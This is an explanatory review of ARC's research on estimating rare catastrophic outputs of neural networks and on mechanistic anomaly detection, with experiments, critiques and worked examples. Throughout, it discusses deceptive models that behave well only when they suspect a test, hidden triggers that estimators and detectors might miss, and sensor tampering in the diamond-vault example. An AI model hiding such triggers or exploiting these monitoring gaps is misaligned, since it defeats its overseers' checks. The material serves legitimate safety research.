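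For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, explicitly to help methods like cumulant propagation, which brought the ratio of depth to width back to 1/64. By September, at least one cumulant method was close to the leaders' accuracy on the public leaderboard, although it used more computation. Phase 1 is the more informative test, because the theory already favoured cumulants on wide, shallow networks. The Phase 1 results don't refute ARC's belief about the best possible algorithm, because entrants may not have found that algorithm. But even for random weights, sampling has so far been matched only on certain shapes of network.

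### Why trained weights are different

Levin's domination condition indicates how little a guarantee for random weights implies about trained ones. If training makes some networks R times as likely as random initialization does, the bound on their average error is R times weaker. The Phase 1 networks have 2.1 million weights, so if training made each weight's value just 1% more likely than it was at initialization, R would be about 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰ and the bound would be useless.

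A weak bound doesn't show that the algorithm actually fails. ARC has studied a case where it can, a network with one very wide hidden layer, random first-layer weights and trained second-layer weights. Let hᵢ be the activations of the hidden neurons and vᵢ the second-layer weights. Before its final activation function, the network computes f = Σᵢ vᵢhᵢ. The fourth-order cumulant of f is a sum over all groups of four hidden neurons,

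Σ vᵢvⱼvₖvₗ κ(hᵢ, hⱼ, hₖ, hₗ),

where κ is the joint cumulant of the four activations. If the second-layer weights are random, these terms have random signs and mostly cancel. Training can choose weights that make them add up instead. Higher-order cumulants have more terms, so there is more cancellation to lose.

Suppose training makes f equal to +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, which a wide enough hidden layer can do almost exactly. Then f has mean 0, variance 1 and third-order cumulant 0, like a standard Gaussian. If the final activation function is ReLU, the true average output is 0.5, but an algorithm that tracks only the first three orders returns the Gaussian's average, 0.40. Averaging about 25 random samples would be as accurate. The even-order cumulants of f, starting with the second, are 1, −2, 16 and −272, so the terms that the algorithm drops are larger than those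 it keeps. Tracking more orders would help with this function, but training could produce another that matches a Gaussian up to any chosen order.

For this network, ARC puts the missing information in the explanation. It approximates f by a polynomial in the inputs and supplies the coefficients as advice, in one table for each degree. The tables fit within the permitted length if the hidden layer has more neurons than the number of samples the estimator is being compared with. ARC believes that an explainer could learn the tables while gradient descent trains the second layer. The estimator must then sum an infinite series to get the cumulants of f from them. In late 2025, ARC could do this by brute force for an extremely wide hidden layer and was looking for a faster method for layers that were large but not extremely wide.

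This is still the most advanced work on trained weights that ARC has described in any detail, and only one of the two layers is trained. When ARC launched the contest in 2026, it said that good white-box estimation for trained networks was difficult "even for tiny models". Some related results meet lower standards. Wu and colleagues cite 2022 work in which Fischer and others used means and covariances to train small networks on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits. Wu and colleagues also trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16 by minimizing a cumulant-based estimate of the error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates got worse as the network became less random.

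### Structured networks as typical draws

Hilton suggests extending the random case to trained networks with an explanation that describes a narrower distribution of weights, from which the trained network looks like a typical draw. The estimator would then need to be accurate only on average over that distribution. ARC connects this to sophistication, which splits an object's description into a structured part and a random remainder. A string of coin flips takes many bits to write down, but its structured part is just the statement that it is random.

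In the half-space problem, for example, suppose the given directions come from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and a different spread along μ than in other directions, so that they tend to point the same way. The explanation needs only μ and two numbers for the spread, and ARC believes it has solved this version apart from some details. But it has no general solution for a Gaussian with an arbitrary covariance matrix, even though that matrix describes the distribution completely. So even after finding the right distribution, one must still find an estimator that works on average for it.

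If the narrower distribution can be anything with a short description, the average running time can equal the worst-case time up to a constant factor. Li and Vitányi proved that this happens under a distribution that favours strings with short programs. A short program can find the slowest input of each length, just as one can find an algorithm's first error. If this program has c bits, not counting the bits that specify the length, the slowest input has a probability of at least about 2⁻ᶜ among strings of that length, so the average time is at least about 2⁻ᶜ times the worst-case time. The constant factor may be enormous in practice, but it doesn't grow with the input length.

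The same argument applies to estimators. "The network of this size on which the estimator is least accurate" is a short description of a distribution containing a single network. An estimator that must be accurate on average for every distribution with a short description must therefore be accurate on that network too, so moving to narrower distributions would gain nothing over requiring worst-case accuracy.

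However, Li and Vitányi's program has to try every possible input, and no training run could search all 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ networks with a million one-bit weights. So the theorem doesn't rule out the proposal if it covers only distributions that a process of realistic length could produce. ARC likewise favours versions of sophistication that limit the running time of the programs involved. Even with a time limit, a training process with more time than the estimator could still search for networks that the estimator gets wrong. But to select for such networks, the process would have to compute something about the correct answers, and an explainer that watched the process could pass that information to the estimator.

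The estimator also has an advantage over the algorithms in Li and Vitányi's theorem, because it receives the description of the distribution. But a short description can be useless if it takes too long to unpack. ARC gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without human data. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to specify its weights, but recovering the weights from this description requires repeating the training. ARC guesses that good advice would be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last.

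Hilton adds that the proposal doesn't quite work as stated. Suppose a network begins by applying a one-way function to its own weights and uses the result to control the rest of the computation. The weights might look entirely random while the result is highly structured. Describing the distribution of the weights would miss that structure, so the explanation would have to describe the result instead. Hilton doesn't propose a general way to find where the structure is in a network's computation.

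### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

All of this assumes that there is structure to find. ARC's informal no-coincidence principle is that when a computation does something that would be extremely unlikely according to a simple probabilistic argument, there is a structural reason for it. In 2025, ARC stated one case of this principle as a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which send different inputs to different outputs.

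Suppose a reversible circuit C maps 3n bits to 3n bits. There are 2²ⁿ inputs whose last n bits are all zero. If C behaves like a random function, each of these inputs produces an output that also ends in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so we expect about 2ⁿ of them to do so. Let P be the property that none do. For n = 5, we expect 32, and the probability of getting none is about 10⁻¹⁴. For larger n, the probability is even smaller, so a circuit with property P would be a very unlikely coincidence unless something about its structure explained it.

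The conjecture is that there is a fast verifier that takes a circuit and a string of advice and meets two conditions:

1. For every circuit with property P, some advice of length polynomial in the circuit's size makes the verifier accept.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes the verifier accept.

The first condition is worst-case, since it covers every circuit with property P, while the second is only average-case. If the verifier had to reject every circuit without P, any advice it accepted would be a proof that the circuit has P. One can encode any Boolean formula in such a circuit so that P holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short proof of unsatisfiability, which most complexity theorists doubt. Allowing the verifier to make mistakes on 1% of random circuits avoids this consequence.

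It also means acceptance doesn't prove anything about a particular circuit. Someone could build a circuit that has property P except on a single input, and the verifier might accept it, because deliberately built circuits can all fall within the 1%. In a neural network, that input might be the dangerous one. The conjecture would support the idea that surprising behaviour always has an explanation, but a convincing explanation could still be false.

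Nobody can refute the conjecture without also proving P ≠ NP. If P and NP were equal, a fast algorithm could check property P exactly, and the verifier could ignore the advice. One could still show that the conjecture conflicts with another widely held assumption. The conjecture concerns circuits, but Wu and colleagues cite work in which Dunbar and Aaronson study wide random neural networks as an alternative setting for it.

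### Obfuscation and watching the training

Obfuscation is the main objection to finding explanations in finished networks. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a program without changing its outputs. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no fast algorithm can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Suppose a program never produces a certain output, for a reason that is obvious from its code. After obfuscation it still never produces that output, but the reason may be impossible to find in a reasonable time.

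This objection doesn't refute the no-coincidence conjecture, which requires only that suitable advice exists. For an obfuscated circuit, the advice can consist of the original circuit, the reason it has the property, and the random bits the obfuscator used. The verifier checks the reason, reruns the obfuscator with the same random bits, and confirms that it produces the obfuscated circuit. Whoever obfuscated the circuit could write this advice quickly, but anyone else might never find it. The objection is therefore about finding explanations, and guaranteeing that they exist doesn't answer it.

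ARC responds by proposing to give the explainer access to the network throughout training. If a training step obscured the network's structure, the explainer would still have the earlier version to work from. ARC also hopes that the explanation will incorporate whatever the model learns as the model learns it. For instance, if a model learned that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but destroy the ozone layer, an estimator with the explanation would account for this when estimating the probability of catastrophe, even if no human knew about the chemicals.

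The reply is correct but incomplete. A record of the training contains everything that went into the weights, but it doesn't by itself explain the model. Training a large model makes a vast number of small changes to the weights, few of which mean anything alone. ARC also has only a rough idea of how to encode structure or what an estimator should do with it. It suspects that the advice will involve some form of compression, and says that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

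Watching the training also requires access to it. A company can monitor its own training runs, but someone who downloads a finished model has only the weights. The developer could supply an explanation with the weights, but the user would have to trust it.

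## Rare events that an average does not register

Even if ARC learns to explain trained networks well enough to match sampling, the third premise in the argument for relaxing the demand could still be false. That premise is that accuracy on average is enough for the intended uses. The main use is estimating the probability of a catastrophe, and sampling is a poor standard for that because samples almost never include one.

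### Why zero is a good guess

Let p be the probability that a run of a model ends in catastrophe. Running the model on m random inputs and taking the share of catastrophes gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/m. Always answering zero gives a squared error of p². Zero is therefore at least as accurate whenever

p² ≤ p(1 − p)/m,

which simplifies to p ≤ 1/(m + 1).

When a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion probability, estimating that probability from a million samples gives an expected squared error of about 10⁻¹⁵, while always estimating zero gives 10⁻¹⁸. About 99.9% of the time, the samples contain no catastrophe, so the sampling estimate is also zero. In nearly all the other cases they contain exactly one, and the estimate is one in a million, which is a thousand times too high. These few overestimates account for almost all of sampling's expected squared error.

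The matching sampling principle allows an estimator as much error as sampling has in the same time. An estimator with time for a million runs could therefore return zero and easily meet the accuracy bound without detecting the catastrophe. The bound applies at every tolerance, so returning zero eventually fails, but only when the estimator has time for about a billion runs. By then, sampling would probably detect the catastrophe too.

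The bound is stricter when the question is about the rare case itself. Suppose one prompt in a billion leads to catastrophe half the time and all other prompts are safe. An estimate of zero for the bad prompt fails the bound at every ε below 1, because a few sampled replies to it would reveal the problem. But a developer has to ask about that prompt specifically. The average probability of catastrophe over all prompts is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and an estimate of zero for that average is again good enough for any practical number of samples.

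### What structure could add

ARC replies that matching sampling is only the minimum, and that a mechanistic estimator should do much better on highly structured networks unless the tolerance is tiny. In the earlier example of a catastrophe that requires three independent one-in-a-million conditions, the estimator could estimate the probability of each condition and multiply the three together.

Even after allowing for measurement error, multiplying the measured frequencies takes far fewer runs than direct sampling. A million runs would be too few, because each condition has a 37% chance of never appearing, and one missing condition makes the estimated product zero. With 100 million runs, each measured frequency is off by about 10% and the product by about 17%. Direct sampling would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ runs to be as accurate.

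The accuracy bound doesn't guarantee this behaviour, since an estimate of zero would meet it until the estimator had time for about 10¹⁸ runs. But there is good reason to expect it. If each condition held half the time, the answer would be 1/8, and an estimate of zero would fail the bound once the estimator had time for eight runs. An estimator that gets this case right mechanistically presumably finds the three conditions and multiplies their probabilities, and the same procedure gives 10⁻¹⁸ when the conditions are rare.

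This reasoning is weaker for parts of a network that matter only in rare cases. Explanations have limited length, and omitting a mechanism active once in a billion runs is barely penalized under the bound. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a similar problem with a method that models a network's activations as combinations of learned features. A "lethality" feature might be very informative about catastrophes but almost useless for modelling typical inputs, so learning it would do little to reduce the average error that the method minimizes. ARC wanted a measure of error more sensitive to whatever affects the probability of catastrophe, and called defining one a major open question.

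Wu and colleagues found direct evidence that structure helps with estimating the probability of rare events in random networks. They replaced the last activation function with a test of whether its input exceeds 3, so that the average output became a small probability. The networks were 256 neurons wide with four hidden layers, and cumulant propagation was given about as much computation as 5,700 samples would take. Its typical error was under 30% even for probabilities near two in a million, about a hundredth of the level below which guessing zero is more accurate than sampling. It remained better than all the alternatives they tried down to about two in 100 million. But a simple threshold in a random network is much easier to analyse than a trigger learned in training.

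### Why tiny probabilities matter

Low-probability estimation means estimating how often a model does something too rare to show up in an affordable number of samples. Formally, given a distribution D of inputs, a model M and a catastrophe detector C, the task is to estimate

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D.

Very small failure rates matter partly because a model may be used very often. If people use a model a billion times a day, a one-in-a-billion failure happens about once a day.

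The other reason is that the probability depends on the distribution as well as on the model. An attacker who finds an input that causes the failure can repeat it at will, which raises the probability from one in a billion to nearly 1 without any change to the model. Ordinary changes in the world can have the same effect, as with Hilton's model that waits for 2032. Under Levin's domination condition, if no input becomes more than K times as likely, neither does the failure. A developer who reduces a failure's probability from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁵ can therefore tolerate a K a million times larger, even though sampling would usually find no failures at either probability.

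The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is especially concerned about a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test. Such a model may be very good at recognizing tests, but it will probably miss one occasionally. ARC argues that these mistakes would make catastrophe much more likely than it is for a harmless model, because catastrophic actions are too complex to happen by accident. An estimate of the probability of catastrophe could then be off by a large factor and still distinguish the two models.

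The argument depends heavily on the detector. The estimates won't separate harmless models from deceptive ones if harmless models set off false alarms more often than deceptive models make mistakes, or if a deceptive model can identify catastrophic actions that the detector can never recognize. The distribution must also include inputs on which a deceptive model would make a mistake. Hilton suggests randomizing details that testers don't know how to fake, such as the name of a future president, in the hope that some combination fools the model. The testers then don't have to find that combination, but the estimator has to detect its effect.

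### Experiments on small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) reports the main experimental comparison of methods. (This is Gabriel Wu, not the Wilson Wu who worked on random networks.) Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. Their harmless stand-in for a catastrophe was the model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) being a particular target token.

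Wu and Hilton wrote eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, English words, Spanish text and Python code ending in a colon. Within each distribution, every token was independent of the others. They developed their methods on four distributions and kept the other four for the final test. For most combinations of model and distribution, they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They estimated the true probabilities from about 4.3 billion samples but limited each method to about 65,000 runs, so few that ordinary sampling would almost always return zero.

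Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare event more common, then corrects the estimate for the change. Suppose the new distribution makes every triggering input 100,000 times as likely, and the event now happens in 10% of runs. Each occurrence counts as 1/100,000 of an event, so the estimate is 0.1/100,000, or one in a million.

The difficulty is finding a suitable distribution. The simpler of two methods, which I will call token reweighting, treats each position in the input separately and raises the probability of tokens that tend to increase the target's score. It identifies these tokens from gradients, which measure how the score responds to small changes in the input. The other method takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring replacements that raise the target's score. Wu and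 Hilton adapted it from a technique for finding "jailbreaks", prompts that make a model ignore its safety training. Because the random walk uses the score of the whole input, it can find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

Quadratic logit decomposition, by contrast, works without finding an input that produces the target. It records the model's last internal state, a list of 512 numbers, for each of n ordinary inputs. It splits each state into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This gives n² artificial states, or about 4.3 billion from 65,000 runs. Sorting makes it possible to count how many of these would produce the target without listing them all.

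Recombining works well when a rare output needs two moderately rare things to happen together. If each has a probability of about 1 in 30,000, both occur together about once in a billion runs. A sample of 65,000 runs would probably include each separately, and the method would then combine them. But if a one-in-a-billion output depends on only one of the two parts, recombining gives no advantage over sampling, and the method needs about a billion runs.

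As a simple baseline, Wu and Hilton also fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and used the curve's tail to estimate how often the target scores highest.

### Importance sampling came out ahead

Squared error would have made zero look excellent, so Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the loss is

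p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability. It is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a simple formula. For each token they scored, they fitted the formula to the true probabilities of the other tokens.

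The average losses over the eight distributions were as follows (lower is better).

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Token reweighting | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance sampling methods beat quadratic logit decomposition at every size. The random walk was the best method on the four-layer model, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. But results varied a lot between distributions. On Spanish text, for example, quadratic logit decomposition beat the random walk at all three sizes.

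When Wu and Hilton gave quadratic logit decomposition many more samples, it improved and then levelled off, still behind importance sampling, which suggests that the assumption of independence is the problem. The importance sampling methods could probably be improved. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* notes that more advanced sampling methods already existed, and that its researchers didn't try them because they were more interested in alternatives.

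This is a negative result for ARC's approach, but a limited one. Hilton acknowledges that the distinction between the two types of method is somewhat arbitrary, since importance sampling uses gradients and quadratic logit decomposition uses only the last hidden layer. None of the methods compared was meant to explain how the earlier layers produced the output.

Importance sampling must also fail in some cases. Wu and Hilton consider a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit summary that is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. Nobody could find an input that gives a particular hash, so importance sampling would return zero. Yet treating the hash as random gives a good estimate of that hash's probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶. A model could hide a trigger in a similar way, and a method that must find the trigger to estimate its probability would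 miss it.

The experiments also differ greatly from the intended use. Real prompts don't consist of independent tokens, and a developer worried about a single output token could block it. Dangerous behaviour is more likely to involve long outputs or a series of actions.

### The ranking depends on the loss

The adjustment formula in these experiments requires true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, rescored the methods without it. Their loss stays finite when the estimate is zero and has a setting for how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. Without the adjustment, the importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

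Parulekar and Liu also tested a new method that reaches a rare event in stages. It starts with a population of artificial internal states and discards those furthest from producing the target token. It then copies the survivors, varies the copies slightly, and repeats the process until enough states produce the target. The estimated probability is the product of the shares that survive each stage. If a tenth survive each of nine stages, for example, the estimate is one in a billion.

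When the loss treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates heavily, quadratic logit decomposition beat the new method because its errors were mostly overestimates. Another weakness of the new method is that the artificial states it finds may not correspond to any possible text.

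The true probabilities are uncertain too. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would occur only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its measured frequency is typically off by about 48%. Parulekar and Liu found this sampling error small compared with most of the methods' errors, but it makes scores for the rarest tokens less reliable.

Under squared error, an estimate of zero is good enough to satisfy ARC's principle for a rare event. Replacing squared error with the Itakura–Saito loss wouldn't fix the principle, because sampling always has some chance of returning zero. Its expected loss would therefore be infinite, and an estimator could match it by returning any positive number. A useful standard for rare events has to specify the largest acceptable relative error directly, because comparison with sampling doesn't supply one.

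### Rare replies and rare queries

Wu and Hilton's experiments ran deterministic models on random inputs. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a harmless reply thousands of times and then a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a harmful reply to a fixed query, averaging over the model's random word choices.

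Importance sampling can also change the model instead of the input. One method creates an unsafe version of the model that gives harmful replies more often, samples from it, and corrects for how much likelier each reply is than under the original model. On benchmarks of misuse and misalignment, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match ordinary sampling. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only about a 5% chance of including even one such reply.

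In ARC's terms, the query is the question and the model's random choices are the input. Angell and colleagues produce a separate estimate for each query, so a dangerous query isn't averaged with safe ones. But someone still has to choose the queries. The unsafe version must also be unsafe in the same ways as the original. If it hardly ever gives the kind of harmful replies that the original gives on rare occasions, a modest sample will probably miss them and the estimate will be too low.

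A 2025 method by Erik Jones and colleagues estimates the risk from queries that nobody has tried. As Parulekar and Liu describe it, the method measures how likely each query in a small test set is to produce a given behaviour, then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, to forecast the risk in a much larger deployment. Suppose the worst of 100 queries produces the behaviour once in a million replies, the worst of 1,000 once in 100,000, and the worst of 10,000 once in 10,000. If the pattern continues, the worst of a million queries would produce it about once in 100 replies.

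Such a forecast uses the whole pattern of small probabilities, so it can predict failures that have not yet appeared. But it assumes that untested queries continue the pattern of tested ones, which is the kind of inference ARC wants mechanistic estimators to avoid. The assumption seems reasonable for failures that become gradually more likely as queries get stranger. It is much less reasonable for a deliberate trigger, because a model could behave perfectly on every query without the trigger, leaving no pattern of failure to extend.

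### Correlations in the world

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, criticizes ARC's plans in *Low Probability Estimation*. ARC has since said that the post predates much of its current agenda, but his main objections concern the problem itself and still apply.

Matolcsi first objects that a model's structure doesn't determine how often its triggers occur. Suppose researchers discover that a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and that each property appears in 2 of every 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three is (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, it is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The correct figure depends on how people write prompts, which even a perfect explanation of the network wouldn't reveal.

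ARC replies that nobody could do better. If the model has learned that unkind prompts tend to be untrue, the explanation should include this, and otherwise the estimator doesn't need information the model lacks. Matolcsi finds this reasonable but thinks it gives up one of the estimator's uses. A model that occasionally becomes hostile to users probably contains no information about how often users will provoke it, so an estimator held to this standard couldn't predict the frequency either. ARC's reply is stronger for a deliberate trigger, since a model that plans to wait for a particular signal presumably has some reason to expect it.

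### Estimates lost in noise

Matolcsi also objects that some triggers are too improbable for even a perfect estimate to help. A model's trigger might be a signal that no one can yet produce, such as the prime factors of a particular 2,048-bit number. Any distribution researchers write down today gives this signal an astronomically small probability. The correct estimate is therefore just as small, and training the model to reduce it would have no noticeable effect. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts this and expects to need more sophisticated methods, but has not proposed any.

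The Alignment Research Center (ARC) illustrates what it hopes such methods would do with a model that acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a certain 3SAT formula. If the formula has 100 random clauses, each with three different variables, a random input satisfies it with an average probability of (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million. This is a reasonable estimate even if nobody can tell whether the formula has any solution. The estimate could be far too low if training selected the formula because it has many solutions. But training would then have used information about the formula, and ARC hopes to give the estimator the same information.

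A reasonable estimate can be useless for a decision about one model. ARC describes functions with N possible inputs. Half of them always return 0, the other half return 1 on a single input (the trigger) and 0 on all others, and no efficient method can tell which are which. The best estimate of a function's average output is 1/(2N). Its squared error is 1/(4N²) for every function, whereas guessing zero has a larger average squared error of 1/(2N²). But the estimate is the same for functions with and without a trigger, and a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it has one.

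### What the model "knows"

Matolcsi's greatest doubt is whether low-probability estimation can work at all for realistic behaviour. One example is estimating how likely a chatbot is to end a reply with "I want to kill you" when it receives ten random English words and writes at least 100 words in response. A reply could reach that ending in a vast number of ways, and Matolcsi doesn't see how anyone could add up their probabilities. If the chatbot can search the web, the probability also depends on what it finds there.

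ARC usually answers, again, that the estimate only has to be as good as what the model, or the process that trained it, "knows". Matolcsi spent a year at ARC trying to understand what this means for an example like the chatbot's story, and still can't explain it. The phrase is clearer for a model that is planning to deceive people, since its plans may depend on the probability it assigns to a certain signal. But then the useful information is in the particular run where the model makes its plan, and researchers would need a way to read it there. Matolcsi doubts that estimating probabilities over a whole distribution of inputs would help them do that.

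## Detecting anomalies one input at a time

Unlike low-probability estimation, which concerns how often a model will fail, mechanistic anomaly detection concerns why the model produced one particular output. A developer with a working detector could catch a model acting deceptively in a given run without predicting how often such runs occur. But an explanation that is accurate on average over training inputs may be wrong about the input that leads to deception.

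### The diamond in the vault

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Paul Christiano, 2022) introduces the idea with the example of a diamond in a vault. ELK, or "eliciting latent knowledge", is the problem of getting a model to report the information it has. Cameras watch the diamond, and an AI model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The owner wants to use these predictions to choose a plan for protecting the diamond. But the predictions look the same whether the diamond stays in place or a robber swaps it for a good fake.

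Christiano proposes starting with a set of training cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is there. Researchers then explain why the model predicts such a specific pattern, with millions of pixels that agree across cameras and over time. The explanation might be that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. When the model predicts in a new case that the diamond will appear, an algorithm checks whether this explanation still applies.

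The image of the diamond normally stays the same from one frame of video to the next because the diamond's atoms stay where they were. That explanation doesn't apply if a robber swaps the diamond between two frames, because the image then stays the same only because the robber built a replica to match it. Christiano argues that even a replica accurate to the last atom would count as an anomaly. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to leave the arrangement unchanged.

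ARC's estimators could be used to carry out the check. Suppose an estimator uses an explanation to correctly predict that the model's average error in training is low. The estimator then uses the same explanation to predict the error on a new input where the model also does well. If the predicted error is low, the explanation covers the input. If it is high, the model did well for some reason that the explanation omits, and the algorithm flags the input.

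This method looks for unusual processing inside the model, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. A model can process a strange input in the usual way, and an ordinary-looking input can trigger a hidden mechanism.

### Christiano's argument

The case for this method rests on five premises.

1. The model's good behaviour in training has an explanation in terms of its weights and inputs.
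2. Researchers can find this explanation in a reasonable time.
3. Bad mechanisms, such as tampering with the cameras, account for at most a small share b of the good-looking outputs in training.
4. Whenever a bad mechanism produces a good-looking output, at least one small explanation of the training behaviour fails to cover that output.
5. A fast algorithm can determine whether such an explanation exists.

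An algorithm can therefore catch every bad mechanism by flagging each output that at least one small explanation of the training behaviour does not cover.

Christiano argues that an explanation exists because the weights fully determine what the model does. One explanation for why a model predicts stable diamonds is that training rewarded accurate predictions, but it must also be possible to explain the predictions from the weights alone. If the model simulates physics in detail, he expects an explanation, in ARC's weaker sense, of why its simulated diamonds persist, but not a proof that they do.

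He thinks finding explanations is hard and there is a good chance it is impossible. He is consoled that in the known examples where ARC's search methods fail, training a model to report honestly would probably fail too, even with correctly labelled data. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* treats telling mechanisms apart as a further assumption, since an algorithm might have a good explanation and still be unable to check quickly which part of it produced a given output.

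The limit on bad mechanisms depends on how carefully people choose the training cases. They must know that the diamond was really there, not just that it appeared to be. This is difficult if nobody noticed the model doing small harmful things during training.

The fourth premise connects explanations to what a model "knows". Christiano told a critic, roughly, that if every small explanation of the training behaviour also applies to the new input, the model doesn't know that anything strange is happening. The critic seemed to think this was a definition that no evidence could refute. Christiano answered that one could look for a counterexample in which training produces a model with a complex, coherent plan to tamper with the sensors, but no small explanation distinguishes the tampering from normal operation. Once ARC has a working method, researchers could also test it on models with known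 hidden mechanisms.

### False alarms and missed anomalies

A detector raises a false alarm when it flags a normal output, and it misses an anomaly when it doesn't flag an output that a bad mechanism produced. The argument treats these two errors differently, as Christiano's simplest case shows.

Suppose the diamond can appear safe through N separate mechanisms, each responsible for some share of the training cases. We don't know which mechanisms are bad, but we know that the bad ones together account for at most a share b of the cases. Any set of mechanisms that accounts for at least 1 − b of the cases might therefore be the complete set of good ones. The detector flags an output if at least one such set leaves out the mechanism that produced it, which happens exactly when that mechanism's share is at most b.

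This detector flags every bad mechanism, because none accounts for more than a share b of the training cases. False alarms come from good mechanisms whose share is also at most b. There are at most N of them, so the detector flags at most a share Nb of the training cases. With 1,000 mechanisms and b equal to one in a million, that is at most one case in 1,000. But if a billion mechanisms each account for one billionth of the cases, and b is also one in a billion, the detector flags every case. Christiano suggests making b smaller or having the AI choose plans whose mechanisms are as varied as those in training.

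The result depends on the explanation listing each mechanism separately. An entry such as "the model predicts whatever the cameras will show" would cover both a safe diamond and a convincing fake, so the detector would miss the fake. The explanation also must not be divisible into individual cases. If it were, removing any single input from it would lose almost nothing, and the detector would flag every input.

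An accuracy guarantee for the training distribution can limit false alarms. If developers set the detector's threshold so that it flags 1% of trusted inputs, it will also flag about 1% of new inputs from the same distribution. If no input is more than K times as likely in use as in training (Levin's domination condition), the false-alarm rate will be at most K times as high.

The same guarantee implies almost nothing about missed anomalies. If one training input in a billion is anomalous, a detector that never flags anything is right 99.9999999% of the time but misses every anomaly. If a bad mechanism is never active in training, whether the detector flags it has no effect on the average. Limiting misses requires an argument that the explanation doesn't also cover the bad mechanism.

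False alarms still matter, because too many make the detector unusable. If people use a model a billion times a day, a false alarm rate of 1% means 10 million false alarms a day. If reviewers can check only 1,000 a day, the rate has to be about one in a million, and a threshold that strict may miss many more anomalies.

A detector can work like an errorless algorithm, which reports when it can't answer, or like an erring one, which may answer wrongly. The first kind can catch attacks that the second misses. Suppose an explanation fails to apply to 0.1% of training inputs. One detector returns "not covered" for these inputs, while another returns "normal" for everything. Both fail to give a reliable verdict on the same 0.1%. But if an attacker finds one of these inputs and submits it a million times, the first detector flags every submission, while the second flags none.

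However, being able to answer "not covered" doesn't make the detector errorless. "Covered" means only that an informal explanation applies, and that explanation may be too broad, whereas a "no" from the spectral test for cliques is a proof. To be errorless, the detector must never pass a bad mechanism. Christiano's fourth premise is that it never does, but nobody has shown this.

### Harmless novelties

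Christiano recognizes that a detector may flag a clever defence against a robber just as readily as it flags tampering. In the vault, the diamond can appear safe because nobody tried to steal it, because the AI stopped a robber, or because someone tampered with the sensors. If the training cases include no robberies, stopping a robber is a new reason for the diamond to appear safe, just as tampering is.

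David Matolcsi, who also criticized ARC's plans for low-probability estimation, gives a more extreme example. A robber sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond falls back into place. No nanobots appeared in training. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition could count this as the usual reason while counting tampering as unusual.

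According to Matolcsi, others at ARC agree that such cases would cause false alarms, but they expect these alarms only in outlandish situations. Matolcsi expects them to occur constantly, even when a robber uses a slightly different drill. Neither side can settle this without an algorithm to test, and Matolcsi isn't sure the disagreement is meaningful yet.

Christiano replies that an AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could still find plans that no human would think of, as long as the diamond appears on camera for the familiar reason. He also argues that if the purpose is to catch deception, people can examine anything new more closely. The second reply is reasonable when new situations are rare and people have time to examine them, but it fails if a pause would itself be catastrophic or if nobody can judge the flagged output.

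He also suggests using a second sensor. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate, and the plate and the camera always agree in training. For a new input, the detector searches for an explanation that accounts for each reading but for as little as possible of their agreement. If the AI stopped the robber, both readings come from the diamond being safe. The explanation needs this link to account for the agreement in training, so it also accounts for the agreement in the new case. If a robber tampered with both sensors, the explanation can attribute each reading to the tampering and leave out the fact that the robber made them match. This leaves the agreement unexplained, so the detector flags the input.

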